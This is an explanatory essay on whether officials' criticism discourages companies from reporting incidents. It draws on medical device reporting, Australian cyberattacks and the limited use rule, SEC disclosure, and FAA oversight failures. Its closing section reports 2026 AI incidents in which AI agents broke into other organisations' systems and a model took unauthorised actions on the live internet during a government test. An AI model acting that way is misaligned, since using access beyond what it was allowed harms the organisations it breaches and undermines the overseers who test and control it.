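Late reporting is easier to measure than non-reporting, because each report should include the date the manufacturer learned of the event. Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis and colleagues used these dates to examine about 4.4 million reports that manufacturers sent the FDA between September 2019 and December 2022. The BMJ published the study in March 2025, and HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late* (2025) summarises it.

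Manufacturers filed 71% of the reports within 30 days of learning of the event, 4.5% between one and six months, and 9.1%, or about 400,000 reports, after more than six months, according to MedTech Dive. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, so the true share of late reports could be considerably higher. The reports described 13,587 deaths, 1.55 million injuries and 2.87 million malfunctions, according to *1 in 3 FDA safety reports filed late* in Becker's Hospital Review.

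HealthDay's *Makers Drag Feet Reporting Medical Device Side Effects* (2025) quotes two possible explanations from the researchers for late reports. Some manufacturers may have knowingly withheld information, while others may have needed time to check what had happened. Neither legally excuses missing the deadline. The study didn't examine whether officials had criticised the companies, so it can't show whether criticism delays reports or makes them more punctual.

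Over half of the late reports came from only three manufacturers and involved 13 devices, according to MedTech Dive. A fault in one company's complaint handling, or a large backlog that it eventually cleared, seems more likely to be the main cause than fear of public criticism. Every device maker deals with the same regulator, so such fear would probably have led to late reports from more companies.

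Backlogs also create a problem for officials who want to criticise late reporters. A company that discovers 50,000 old complaints and files them all will look far slower in these statistics than one that leaves its old complaints unreported. If the FDA published a list of the slowest companies without allowing for this, it could discourage other companies from looking for old complaints and reporting them. The agency could avoid much of the problem by listing backlogs that companies found and reported themselves separately from those that inspectors found.

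The researchers recommended more active enforcement. An editorial published with the study went further and called for active surveillance using data from routine health care, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025). Regulators could then look for harm in patients' medical records without waiting for manufacturers to decide which complaints to report.

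## How have officials' statements changed what companies say about cyberattacks?

Officials often blame a company after a cyberattack, although it is also the victim of a crime, whereas they seldom blame a drug's maker when they warn the public about a drug. They may blame the attacked company while its engineers are still working with government experts, as Australian ministers did in 2022. Australians have argued since about whether this made other companies more guarded.

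### What ministers said about Optus

Just before 7 pm on 21 September 2022, Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company, called the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). The ASD is an intelligence agency that also helps organisations recover from cyberattacks, but it is not a regulator. A hacker had stolen personal data on 9.8 million people, in a country of about 25 million. For 2.8 million of them, the data included details such as licence and passport numbers.

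Five days later, Clare O'Neil, the minister for cyber security, said on national television that Optus had "effectively left the window open". She rejected the company's description of the attack as sophisticated and called it "quite a basic hack", according to The Record's *Australian cybersecurity minister lambasts Optus for 'unprecedented' hack* (2022).

Bill Shorten, the minister for government services, joined O'Neil at a press conference 11 days after the breach. Shorten's agency had written to Optus on 27 September to ask which customers had used health insurance or welfare records to prove their identity, and it was still waiting for an answer. Shorten told Optus that this was no time to listen to "the lawyers and the damage control merchants" (Australian Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten and Minister O'Neil doorstop at the Commonwealth Parliamentary Office, Melbourne*).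 O'Neil complained that Optus had only emailed the 10,200 people whose data the hacker had already put online.

O'Neil's television remarks were about weak security, but the complaints at the press conference were mostly that Optus was slow to share information. Those complaints gave the next company a reason to share it sooner. O'Neil also thanked Optus for working with the government on technical matters and helping the police, and Shorten acknowledged that it was cooperating in some areas, though few people are likely to remember these remarks.

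O'Neil may not have used anything that Optus had told the government in confidence. Two days before the interview, a journalist had posted the hacker's claim that the system required no login. But executives at other companies couldn't have known where O'Neil got the information, and some might have assumed that Optus had given it to the government in confidence.

### What other companies made of it

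On 8 November James Paterson, an opposition senator, raised the matter with Rachel Noble, the head of the ASD. Paterson had met 20 to 30 corporate security chiefs since the attack. He told the Australian Senate (2022) that the minister's criticism of Optus in the middle of the crisis had alarmed all of them and made them "think twice" about sharing information if they became victims themselves. He said they couldn't assure their chief executives that the government wouldn't use the information against the company in public.

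Noble replied that this "certainly wasn't our experience with either Optus or Medibank". Hackers attacked Medibank, a health insurer, a few weeks after Optus. The law required both companies to report the attacks, and Noble said both also willingly gave the ASD technical information, which the law didn't require.

Medibank's behaviour is more informative than Optus's, because Optus had called the ASD before any minister criticised it. Medibank's executives had presumably seen how ministers treated Optus, and they cooperated anyway. But this is only one company, and with so many customers' data at stake, it had little chance of keeping the attack secret.

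Neither Paterson nor Noble was neutral. Paterson was using private conversations to attack a political opponent, and the security chiefs were describing what they might do rather than what they had done. Noble was giving evidence beside a government minister and had good reason to protect the ASD's relationship with companies. The agency also can't easily count the companies that decide not to call it.

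Paterson made the same argument at a conference in 2023, adding that security chiefs would now "call the lawyers instead" of the ASD, according to iTnews' *Gov needs to rebuild bridges with CISOs* (2023). One lawyer had told him it was impossible to assure clients that sharing information with the government carried no legal risk. That advice would have been sound even if ministers had said nothing about Optus, because customers could sue and regulators could investigate.

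Companies were also calling their lawyers long before the Optus attack. In evidence published by Senator James Paterson (June 2021), Noble said that the ASD had sometimes spent "nearly a week negotiating with lawyers" to obtain basic data from a victim's network. iTnews' *ASD chief pushes incident response takeover laws to avoid chasing attack victims* gives one of Noble's examples, in which the ASD saw media reports of an attack with national effects and had to ask the company about it. The company didn't want to talk and was still slow to help five days later. By day 14, its network was still down and the ASD could offer only generic advice. Three months later, the company was infected again.

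On the same occasion, Noble praised three companies, including the logistics firm Toll, as "very brave" for speaking publicly about attacks. Yet officials had indirectly criticised Toll's cooperation with them after an attack in 2020. A company can evidently be open with the public without cooperating to the government's satisfaction, or the reverse.

### The decline the ASD reported in 2024

By 2024 the ASD itself was describing, in a submission to parliament, companies' "steadily declining willingness to share information in a timely fashion", according to iTnews' *ASD sees "frequency, richness" of cyber info sharing fall away*. It was receiving fewer reports, with less technical detail, and the problem was worst among operators of critical infrastructure. Stephanie Crowe, a senior ASD official, told a parliamentary inquiry that companies were proactively reporting fewer incidents, though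 InnovationAus' *Falloff in cyber reports as businesses lawyer up* quotes Crowe as calling this a "relative decline".

This looks like the chilling effect Paterson predicted, but the evidence is weak. Neither article gives a figure, and a relative decline could mean reports grew more slowly than attacks. The ASD was also asking parliament for a law to encourage reporting, so it had a reason to stress the problem.

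The ASD didn't blame ministers either. It attributed part of the decline to growing regulation, which had led companies to check their obligations before saying anything. According to Parliament of Australia's *Evidence to the Committee*, the agency thought companies hesitated mainly because other parts of government might use the information they shared to take regulatory action. The ASD answers to a minister and would be unlikely to blame one in writing, so its explanation doesn't rule out an effect from ministers' statements. Still, the ASD's explanation fits the lawyers' behaviour, which began before 2022 and could have become more common as the rules multiplied.

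Government bodies also under-report incidents, which suggests that fear of regulators and customers isn't the whole explanation. Only 35% of federal bodies reported at least half of the incidents they observed in 2024–25, up from 32% the year before, according to Cyber Daily's *Government agencies simply aren't reporting cyber incidents to the ASD* (2026). These bodies have no shareholders or competitors. Some may fear embarrassment, but others probably think a minor incident isn't worth the paperwork.

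### What the limited use rule covers

Paterson had asked Noble in 2022 about a safe harbour, meaning a guarantee that information a company shared with the government would not be used against the company, for instance in court. Regulators could still have pursued the company with other evidence. Noble called a safe harbour "a most excellent idea" from the ASD's point of view. The minister at the hearing, Jenny McAllister, was more cautious and pointed out that companies also have a duty to protect their customers' data and limit the harm if it is stolen.

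The government settled on something weaker, a limited use rule, which restricts the purposes for which officials may use what a company tells them. It became law on 29 November 2024 (Australian Signals Directorate, 2024). A separate version covers the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who manages the government's response to major attacks.

Suppose a retailer discovers that a thief has copied a customer database that its staff had left on the internet without a password, and it calls the ASD to explain the mistake. The ASD may not pass this on to the privacy regulator for use in an investigation of the retailer, and if the regulator asks, the ASD won't confirm that an incident occurred. A court can't make ASD staff testify about what they learned. This protection never expires, and it also applies if the retailer's lawyer or a security contractor makes the call.

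The regulator can still investigate. If it reads about the theft in a newspaper, it can use its own powers to demand documents from the retailer that may reveal the missing password. The Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD's role in cyber security* (2024), a guide for lawyers, therefore warns that the rule is not a safe harbour in the sense of a shield from legal liability. The table summarises the main cases.

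| What the retailer does | Does the limited use rule apply? |
|---|---|
| Volunteers the details to the ASD or the Coordinator | Yes |
| Files a report that the law requires | No |
| Gives the same details directly to another agency | No |
| Publishes the details | No |
| Hands over documents that a regulator demands | No |

Prosecutors may still use information covered by the rule in a case about giving officials false information or obstructing them. A coroner or royal commission may also use it.

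The rule removes some of the risk of asking the ASD for help. It does little to protect a company if the incident becomes public, because customers can still sue and regulators can still impose fines. A company that hopes nobody will find out therefore has only slightly more reason to ask. The rule should matter more to a company that expects the incident to become public anyway and is only deciding how much to tell the ASD.

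The rule also does little to prevent the kind of criticism Optus faced, because it doesn't cover information that is already lawfully public. A minister can still go on television and call a widely reported hack basic. The law does restrict how officials disclose details that a company gave in confidence, which may reassure security chiefs who feared that a minister would repeat their words in an interview. Before the bill passed, water industry representatives had asked for limits on publishing information that might damage a company's reputation.

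Businesses were divided over the bill. The Australian Institute of Company Directors thought it struck the right balance, while the body that runs Australia's internet domain names doubted that it would make reluctant companies any more open. When the Australian Information Security Association asked its members which part of the legislative package would do the most good, they ranked limited use last. The superannuation funds' association wanted a ban on any enforcement action over incidents that companies had reported to the Coordinator. Companies would benefit from such a ban even if it didn't lead to more reports, so their support for it is weak evidence that it would increase reporting.

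Optus was among the companies that asked for stronger protection. In its submission to the government, it said it had to give regulators extensive information while still dealing with the attack, and compared this to asking firefighters to identify the cause of a blaze while putting it out. It proposed that regulators make no formal requests beyond basic notifications for at least a month, and that only the agency receiving information for operational purposes could use it. It also argued that early accounts are often incomplete and could later be taken out of context.

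That last point is plausible, since a company may need weeks to work out what happened. But Optus had its own interests at stake, because it was fighting a class action in which the customers' lawyers wanted a report that Optus had commissioned on the breach. Its submission concentrated on regulators and legal liability and didn't complain about ministers' remarks. Optus may have cared less about the remarks than about the lawsuits, or it may have seen no advantage in reopening an argument with the government it was trying to persuade.

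A month without questions could also have hurt customers. Shorten's agency needed the list of health insurance numbers within days so that it could watch for fraud. Any rule that separates the emergency response from the investigation has to specify which of the two includes such requests.

### The air crash report

A court case about a 2017 plane crash shows how easily a company can lose this kind of protection. *Cyber security*, by the law firm Mallesons, explains what the case means for companies that suffer cyberattacks.

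The aircraft belonged to the Australian International Aviation College. Investigators from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which establishes the causes of accidents, arrived within two days. Later that month the college finished its own preliminary report on the crash and gave it to the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, the regulator, along with a plan to resume flying. The regulator said the next day that it had no issue with the plan. In October the college told the investigators that the report existed and suggested they formally request a copy, which they did.

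In 2021 an injured person sued the college for negligence, and the person's lawyers subpoenaed the report from the regulator. The college argued that a transport safety law made the report restricted information, but in December 2024 the Supreme Court of New South Wales disagreed. The law restricted the report's contents only when they were held by the investigators or people the investigators had allowed to see it. The college had given the regulator its own copy, so the law didn't protect that copy.

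The new cyber rules are broader than the transport law, but Mallesons thinks they share this weakness. If a company reports an attack to the ASD and then sends the same document to three other agencies as a courtesy, claimants may be able to seek it from those agencies too. The firm suggests that companies consider telling the Coordinator and letting the Coordinator pass the information on.

If companies follow this advice, the rule will change how they disclose as well as how much. Agencies that used to hear directly from a company might hear later, or hear only what the Coordinator chooses to send. This could be worthwhile if the Coordinator receives a fuller account than any of those agencies would have. But it would make the number of reports to any single agency harder to interpret.

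Mallesons also identifies a problem that no court has settled. A regulator might learn of an attack in confidence from the Coordinator, then read about it in a newspaper. The news report would normally entitle the regulator to start asking questions, but the company could argue that the regulator was acting on the confidential tip. Until a court decides, a cautious lawyer will probably assume that telling the Coordinator carries some risk.

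### Have companies reported more since 2024?

The ASD responded to 1,524 incidents in the year to June 2026, up 21.6% from 1,253 the year before, according to Xinhua's *Australian cyber incident responses up 21 pct year-on-year* (2026). The Australian Department of Defence had reported an 11% increase for the previous year in *Annual Cyber Threat Report highlights persistent threat to individuals* (2025). Growth sped up after the limited use rule took effect, as would be expected if the rule had encouraged companies to come forward.

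But these are incidents that the ASD handled, and it found many of them itself instead of hearing about them from companies. In 2025–26 it issued over 4,400 warnings about possible attacks, nearly 80% more than the year before. These warnings helped victims identify more than 360 incidents, according to *Australia's spies are sharing intelligence with hacking targets* (Martin, 2026). One alert, which the ASD sent to 340 organisations about flaws in a web hosting program, led victims to identify more than 60 of those incidents.

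If the incidents found through tip-offs also grew by 80%, there were roughly 200 the year before. Excluding tip-off cases from both years leaves 1,053 incidents in 2024–25 and 1,164 in 2025–26, an increase of about 11%, roughly half the headline figure. This estimate assumes the ASD counted all the tip-off cases in its totals, which isn't certain. The defence minister blamed AI for helping attackers find weaknesses faster, so attacks may also have become more common. We therefore can't tell from the remaining increase whether companies became more willing to report.

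Some anecdotes are also encouraging. Michael Boyd, an ASD director, described a company that was reluctant to talk until officials explained the limited use rule, after which it "shared a lot more than we thought they would". Breen (2026), in *Government Isn’t the ‘Fun Police’ Anymore*, also quotes Anthony Cooke, a lawyer in New Zealand, which has no such rule. Cooke described a ransomware attack on a business operating in Australia and New Zealand. The Australian arm gave the authorities full details, including the ransom and technical evidence, while the New Zealand arm held back because of the legal uncertainty.

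Cooke's example is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same attack hit both arms of the business. However, the 2024 laws also required many Australian businesses to report ransom payments, so part of the Australian arm's disclosure may have been compulsory. The technical evidence is more informative, if the business volunteered it. Both anecdotes concern candour, which the ASD's totals can't measure, and both come from people who favour such rules.

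### American laws on reporting cyberattacks

American companies have more duties to tell the public about cyberattacks, but the penalties for not doing so can be small. Every state requires companies to notify residents when a breach exposes certain personal data. Most states cap the penalty for failing to notify them at $1 million or less, while an average American breach costs about $9 million, according to the Atlantic Council's *Who's afraid of the SEC*, a 2023 paper in favour of stricter disclosure rules.

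The comparison overstates the reward for staying silent, because a company has to pay for repairs and loses business whether or not it discloses the attack. But silence could still be cheaper. With a penalty of $1 million and a 30% chance of exposure, the expected penalty is $300,000, and notifying millions of customers and paying for credit monitoring could easily cost more. In one survey that the Atlantic Council cites, 72% of respondents who had experienced a breach said they hadn't disclosed it, though the law may not have required all of them to.

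Congress chose confidential reporting for critical infrastructure. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which publishes only anonymised summaries. Like the Australian rule, the Act limits how governments may use a report to regulate the company that made it, but its limits also cover compulsory reports.

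The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell shares to the public, took the opposite approach. In 2022 it proposed that these companies publicly disclose material cyber incidents, meaning those a reasonable shareholder would probably consider important when deciding whether to invest. A company has four business days to report an incident, counted from when it decides the incident is material rather than when it discovers the attack. The SEC foresaw that companies might put off this decision, and told them to make it as soon as reasonably practicable.

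### How one statement moved the filings

The SEC adopted its final rule in July 2023. The rule added a new category, Item 1.05, to the form that companies use to announce important news. Companies could already announce other events voluntarily under Item 8.01.

Some companies began using Item 1.05 for incidents that they hadn't found to be material, or hadn't finished assessing. On 21 May 2024 Erik Gerding, who led the SEC division that oversees company filings, published a statement encouraging them to report such incidents under a different item, such as Item 8.01. He was concerned that investors would otherwise confuse minor incidents with serious ones, and stressed that he did not want to discourage voluntary disclosure. Companies then used Item 8.01 more.

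Companies can disclose just as many incidents after such a statement even if Item 1.05 filings fall, so anyone who counts only those filings could mistake the change for a chilling effect. Suppose 20 companies announce cyber incidents in the six months before the statement, all under Item 1.05, although only five of the incidents are material. In the next six months, another 20 companies announce incidents, five under Item 1.05 and 15 under Item 8.01. Item 1.05 filings fall by 75%, but investors hear about the same number of incidents.

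The change of heading may still affect how much companies reveal. Under Item 1.05, a company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. Item 8.01 doesn't require these details, so a company can write much less. Comparing what companies wrote under the two headings would test this better than counting the filings.

Gerding was giving guidance and criticised nobody, but the response to his statement shows that companies and their lawyers read officials' statements closely and will change their filings without any change in the law. A public rebuke might get a similar response if the official said exactly what companies should do differently. A phrase like "left the window open" gives lawyers much less guidance on what to change.

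### The SolarWinds lawsuit

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company, and its head of security, Timothy Brown. Russian hackers had used the company's software to break into government agencies and businesses, an attack that came to light in December 2020. The SEC accused SolarWinds of misleading investors by exaggerating its security and playing down the risks it knew about.

Business groups and security executives objected that the SEC's case would make companies less candid. The SEC relied partly on internal messages in which employees described weaknesses. If such messages could be used in a lawsuit, employees might stop writing them, and managers would then know less about their own systems. Security chiefs who feared personal liability might also ask lawyers to remove most of the information from every public statement.

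The reply to the critics is that the SEC objected to the gap between what SolarWinds told investors and what its staff told each other. A company can close that gap by being more honest in public, but it can also do so by writing less down, which may be easier. The critics had an interest in avoiding lawsuits, but their argument doesn't depend on their motives, and the earlier point about internal investigations supports it. Nobody appears to have measured whether security staff wrote less after the case.

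In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims against SolarWinds, including those about what the company said after the attack. The judge let the SEC continue with claims about a security statement that the company had posted on its website years earlier, but the SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025. The outcome probably made companies less afraid that the SEC would second-guess disclosures they make in the confusion after an attack. It was less reassuring for companies that advertise good security while their own engineers complain internally about password problems.

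### Microsoft and the Cyber Safety Review Board

The Cyber Safety Review Board was closer to an aviation investigator. The US government set it up in 2022 to study major cyber incidents, with members from government and industry. It could not punish companies or force them to provide evidence.

In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report, released in April 2024, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised the company over its public explanation, published in September 2023, of how the hackers probably got the key. Microsoft later realised that it had no evidence for an important part of that explanation, but didn't correct it until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

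Microsoft's correction is a rare case in which pressure from an official body visibly made a company's public account more accurate. The correction came before the report, so it was prompted by the private questions rather than by published criticism. But Microsoft knew that a report was coming, and it would have looked worse if the mistake had still been on its website that April. The private questions may have worked largely because a public report would follow.

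Microsoft cooperated fully with the Cyber Safety Review Board's review, as the board acknowledged, but the board still criticized it harshly. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft had little choice, because it sells so much software to the government. A smaller company with fewer government customers might have decided it was safer not to help the board at all.

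The board ended too soon to tell whether others would draw that conclusion. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members, along with those of its other advisory committees, while the board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies.

Australia had by then created its own Cyber Incident Review Board, which reviews incidents without assigning fault. Its designers had studied the American board and Australia's transport investigators. They gave it the power to compel companies to provide information, so a company that dislikes how the board treated another company can't refuse to take part. The board can obtain documents this way, but an engineer who knows what went wrong can still answer its questions accurately without volunteering anything more.

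## What is lost when officials keep quiet?

Officials who keep quiet may preserve companies' cooperation, but people can't protect themselves from a danger they haven't heard about. A surgeon who knows that a stapler sometimes jams can prepare for it or use something else. Silence also removes a deterrent. Johnson found that OSHA's press releases about some workplaces made neighbouring workplaces more careful. And a regulator that values cooperation too highly may stop enforcing its rules, and then the reports it receives do little good.

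### How a regulator gets too close

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator becomes so close to the companies it oversees that it puts their concerns ahead of its mission. It needn't involve bribery. NLR describes a gradual version, in which an industry's record improves, the public loses interest and the regulator's budget stops growing, while the industry becomes more complicated. The regulator then has to rely on companies for information. An inspector who fines an airline this year may worry about hearing less from it next year.

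The US transportation secretary commissioned a review of the FAA in 2008, after the Southwest case described below. The resulting report, *Managing Risks in Civil Aviation* (Stimpson, Babbitt and colleagues, 2008), warned that the agency's structure could increase the risk of capture. Most of its airline inspectors dealt with a single airline, full time, for many years. The reviewers also saw a safeguard in the fact that a crash is a disaster for an airline's business, which makes the airline's interests overlap with the public's more than a polluter's would.

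Regulatory capture is hard to recognise from outside. When a regulator is lenient towards a company that disclosed an incident, it may be encouraging disclosure or doing the company a favour. Whether the regulator makes the company fix the problem is a better sign than leniency.

### Southwest's overdue inspections

In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large piece of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights. On 15 March 2007, Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had missed these inspections on 46 aircraft.

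The rules required Southwest to ground the uninspected aircraft. Instead, the FAA's principal maintenance inspector for the airline let them keep flying and encouraged Southwest to use the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, which would spare it a penalty. The aircraft made 1,451 more flights over eight days, carrying about 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected them, it found cracks in five.

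Calvin Scovel, the Transportation Department's inspector general, investigated after two FAA inspectors took their complaints to Congress. In *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines*, Scovel (2008) blamed an "overly collaborative relationship" between the FAA office and Southwest. The same inspector could accept a disclosure and close the case without a manager reviewing it. Southwest's representative had worked for that inspector at the FAA and joined the airline within two weeks of leaving. The FAA had also kept accepting Southwest's disclosures without making sure that the airline had fixed the underlying problem, although the programme required a fix. Southwest had broken four safety orders a total of eight times since December 2006.

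The inspector later admitted allowing the flights and explained that grounding the aircraft would have had "negative consequences for the FAA". This closely matches the standard description of regulatory capture, except that the inspector cited the agency's interests rather than the airline's. One colleague who blew the whistle lost oversight duties for five months because of an unsubstantiated anonymous complaint, while the inspector moved to another FAA office.

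The main failure was weak enforcement. The FAA knew that the inspections were overdue and had the power to ground the aircraft. Grounding makes disclosure more expensive, and some airlines might hesitate to report because of it, but a disclosure programme has little safety value if a company can keep running the risk it has just reported.

Secrecy probably prolonged the failure. A whistleblower had been urging the FAA since 2006 to review whether Southwest was following the agency's safety orders, but Scovel found that the FAA didn't start the review until details of the 2007 disclosure became public. The FAA then proposed a fine of more than $10 million.

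The FAA also tightened the disclosure programme. From May 2008 an FAA manager and a senior officer at the airline both had to sign each disclosure, and the FAA manager had to confirm that the airline had fixed the cause before closing the case. The agency agreed to examine repeated disclosures of the same violation more closely, and began writing a rule to bar former inspectors for two years from representing an airline they had inspected. It refused to rotate supervisory inspectors between offices, partly because moving the principal inspectors every three years would cost $12 million a year.

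None of these changes made disclosures public. Stimpson and colleagues compared the programme with those of nine other federal agencies and concluded that its rules were already stricter than most, but the FAA hadn't followed them. They recommended keeping the reports confidential and having the inspector general audit how the FAA handled them.

Their review also contains a rare observation of how reporting changed after public criticism. In April 2008 a congressional committee held a highly publicised hearing about Southwest and the FAA. Some airlines told the reviewers that their employees' safety reports dropped substantially straight afterwards. By September, reporting across the industry seemed to be close to its earlier level. This suggests a chilling effect that lasted months at most, but the reviewers gave no figures. The reports also came from employees, not companies, and much of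 the criticism was of the FAA.

Criticising a regulator for leniency can also quickly make it stricter. Within days of the hearing, a nationwide FAA audit found problems at American Airlines, which grounded more than 350 aircraft and cancelled 3,100 flights. Many people then accused the agency of overreacting. Stimpson and colleagues thought the disruption was avoidable, because American had 18 months to do the work and FAA inspectors could have checked it before the deadline.

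The hearing didn't fix the FAA's wider problems. A year later Scovel told senators that the agency had missed inspections at seven other major airlines, according to the Associated Press' *Investigator* (2009). AVweb's *DOT* summarises a later inspector general's report that again criticised the FAA's oversight of Southwest, this time for accepting the airline's argument that certain problems posed little risk.

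### Device reports that surgeons couldn't see

Douglas Kwazneski was helping to remove an appendix when the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He searched the FDA's public database for similar failures and found nothing. But in a survey of leading surgeons, more than two-thirds said they had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

The FDA had allowed some device makers to send reports to an internal database instead of the public one. *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a 2019 KFF Health News investigation, revealed that the public database received 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions in 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the internal one. The internal database had received at least 1.1 million reports about all kinds of devices since the start of that year. Even Robert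 Califf, who ran the FDA until 2017, hadn't heard of the programme.

The programme had begun as a way to reduce paperwork. Makers of certain devices could send the FDA a periodic summary of well-known problems instead of reporting each event separately, but they still had to report deaths individually. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped set it up, recalled that about 15 staff had been reviewing thousands of reports a month, many nearly identical. Jeff Shuren, who led the FDA's device centre, defended the programme's purpose while announcing its end, saying in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that it had let reviewers concentrate on new and poorly understood risks.

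That is a good reason to accept summaries, but not to keep them from surgeons, who might not have known about a risk that was well known inside the FDA. The usual argument for confidentiality, that it encourages people to come forward, was also weak here because the law already required manufacturers to report.

The secrecy could have rewarded companies whose products failed often. A former device company manager told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors only the public reports. Under a related exemption, one public report about pelvic mesh could represent as many as 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits.

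In 2017, the FDA started requiring a public notice with the total number of events in each summary, and it ended the programme in 2019. The files it then released hold over six million events, according to the FDA. KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database* reported that the unpublished reports more than doubled the known total for staplers and staples from 2011 to 2018, to nearly 110,000.

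These totals don't show how often staplers fail, but the FDA had all the reports and still kept staplers in its lowest risk class, which also includes tongue depressors. So the agency had failed to act on its data as well as to publish it. In March 2019 it wrote to doctors about stapler safety, and in October 2021 it moved internal staplers to a higher class and required makers to submit new ones for review before sale. FDA's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Certain Surgical Staplers* (2021) records that everyone who commented on the proposal, including industry, supported the change.

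The investigation may not be the only reason the FDA sent its letter to doctors. The letter came out just after the investigation, but it included an analysis of reports up to March 2018, so the agency may already have been working on it.

Ending the exemption also distorted the public figures. Medtronic, a large stapler maker, publicly reported about 1,000 staple malfunctions or injuries in 2015 and 11,000 in 2018. Most of that increase probably came from reports that would previously have gone to the internal database.

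The programme that replaced it still accepts summaries of some malfunctions, but it publishes them and does not accept them for deaths or serious injuries. Manufacturers can still ask for other exemptions, according to RAPS.

### The close calls near Washington

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following a charted route along the Potomac that passed beneath the approach to one of the runways. A helicopter flying over the riverbank at the route's maximum height would have passed only about 75 feet below an aeroplane coming in to land.

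Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the NTSB's analysis the following year. The figures in the table come from her *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026).

| Source of data | What it recorded near the airport | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports through airline programmes | Close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes, 2020–2024 | 1.5 |
| Radar data | Helicopters on two routes passing within 500 feet of aeroplanes, 2018–2025 | 5.6 |
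| Collision-avoidance systems | Instructions telling pilots to take evasive action, 2023–2025 | 15 |
| The FAA's automated risk system | Helicopters and aeroplanes within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, 2021–2024 | 390 |

The definitions differ too much to add these numbers together, and most of the encounters in the last row were not near collisions. Gizmodo reported that 85 of 15,214 close encounters were serious. Even so, 85 serious encounters near one airport should have caused concern.

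The FAA's automated system produced 874 reports on the area between June 2022 and May 2025, and its reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule, and one manager admitted that they could judge the same event differently. Pilots and controllers had meanwhile been voluntarily reporting close calls, but the reviewers didn't normally look at those reports.

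After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route. The FAA didn't act on the proposal. It also refused to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart, saying that "hotspots" referred to hazards on the ground. The NTSB found no evidence that the agency had carried out the annual route reviews its own rules required.

The main failure was that the FAA didn't use the data it had. Limited access to data made things worse. The airline couldn't see the radar data or the automated reports, and helicopter operators often didn't know they had set off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures once it found out. The FAA itself designed the route and ran the control tower, so weak enforcement against a company wasn't the problem.

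Fear doesn't explain all of the missing information either. The Army helicopter brigade had no reports on file of near midair collisions around the airport, yet investigators found its pilots generally felt free to raise safety concerns. The pilots may have thought reporting was too much trouble or wouldn't change anything. Giving more protection to people who report would do little to solve either problem.

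The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* severely criticised the FAA. It listed the placement of the route, and the agency's failure to review it or to act on earlier recommendations, as part of the probable cause. The NTSB also found that managers in the FAA's air traffic organisation had failed to encourage open communication or a just culture. The FAA had already removed the dangerous part of the route from its charts in March 2025, three days after the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation to restrict it.

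### Warning people without exposing reporters

Officials can keep a report confidential and still warn people about the hazard it describes. The FAA could have announced that helicopters were regularly passing within 500 feet of airliners near Reagan airport without naming a pilot or quoting a report. The NTSB has now recommended a public database of such encounters. Much of the data could come from radar, so publishing it would give pilots little reason to stop reporting.

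A warning is harder to separate from criticism when only a few companies make the product. Two companies dominate the stapler market, so any warning about staplers affects both. If the FAA had announced in March 2007 that 46 airliners had missed their crack inspections, reporters would soon have identified the airline. The airline would then have suffered some harm for disclosing the problem, but officials could have limited that harm by saying that the airline had come forward. Keeping passengers or patients ignorant to spare a company is much harder to defend than causing it that harm.

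The three cases are weaker evidence for criticising companies than for criticising regulators. Southwest had told the FAA about its missed inspections, and device makers had sent the FDA their reports. The larger problem was how the regulators responded, and a captured regulator is unlikely to criticise itself publicly. Whistleblowers, an inspector general, journalists and accident investigators exposed these failures instead.

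Investigators need information from inside the FAA, which its staff may be afraid to give. During the Washington investigation, the agency repeatedly failed to supply information that the NTSB had requested. One FAA air traffic safety specialist, who said she was harassed for objecting to unsafe practices, wouldn't speak to investigators until her retirement was final.

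## How did officials respond to the AI incidents disclosed in 2026?

The FAA had years of data on the helicopters near Washington and made little use of it. Officials dealing with AI in 2026 had much less information, because most of the incidents began in companies' own tests. The public learned of them from AI developers, companies that AI models had broken into, independent researchers and government testers, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an article by the AI policy research centre GovAI. None became public through the mandatory reporting rules that some governments already had. Officials who criticised an AI company that year were therefore often using information the company had volunteered.

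### Tests and promises, July to September

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported five days later that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

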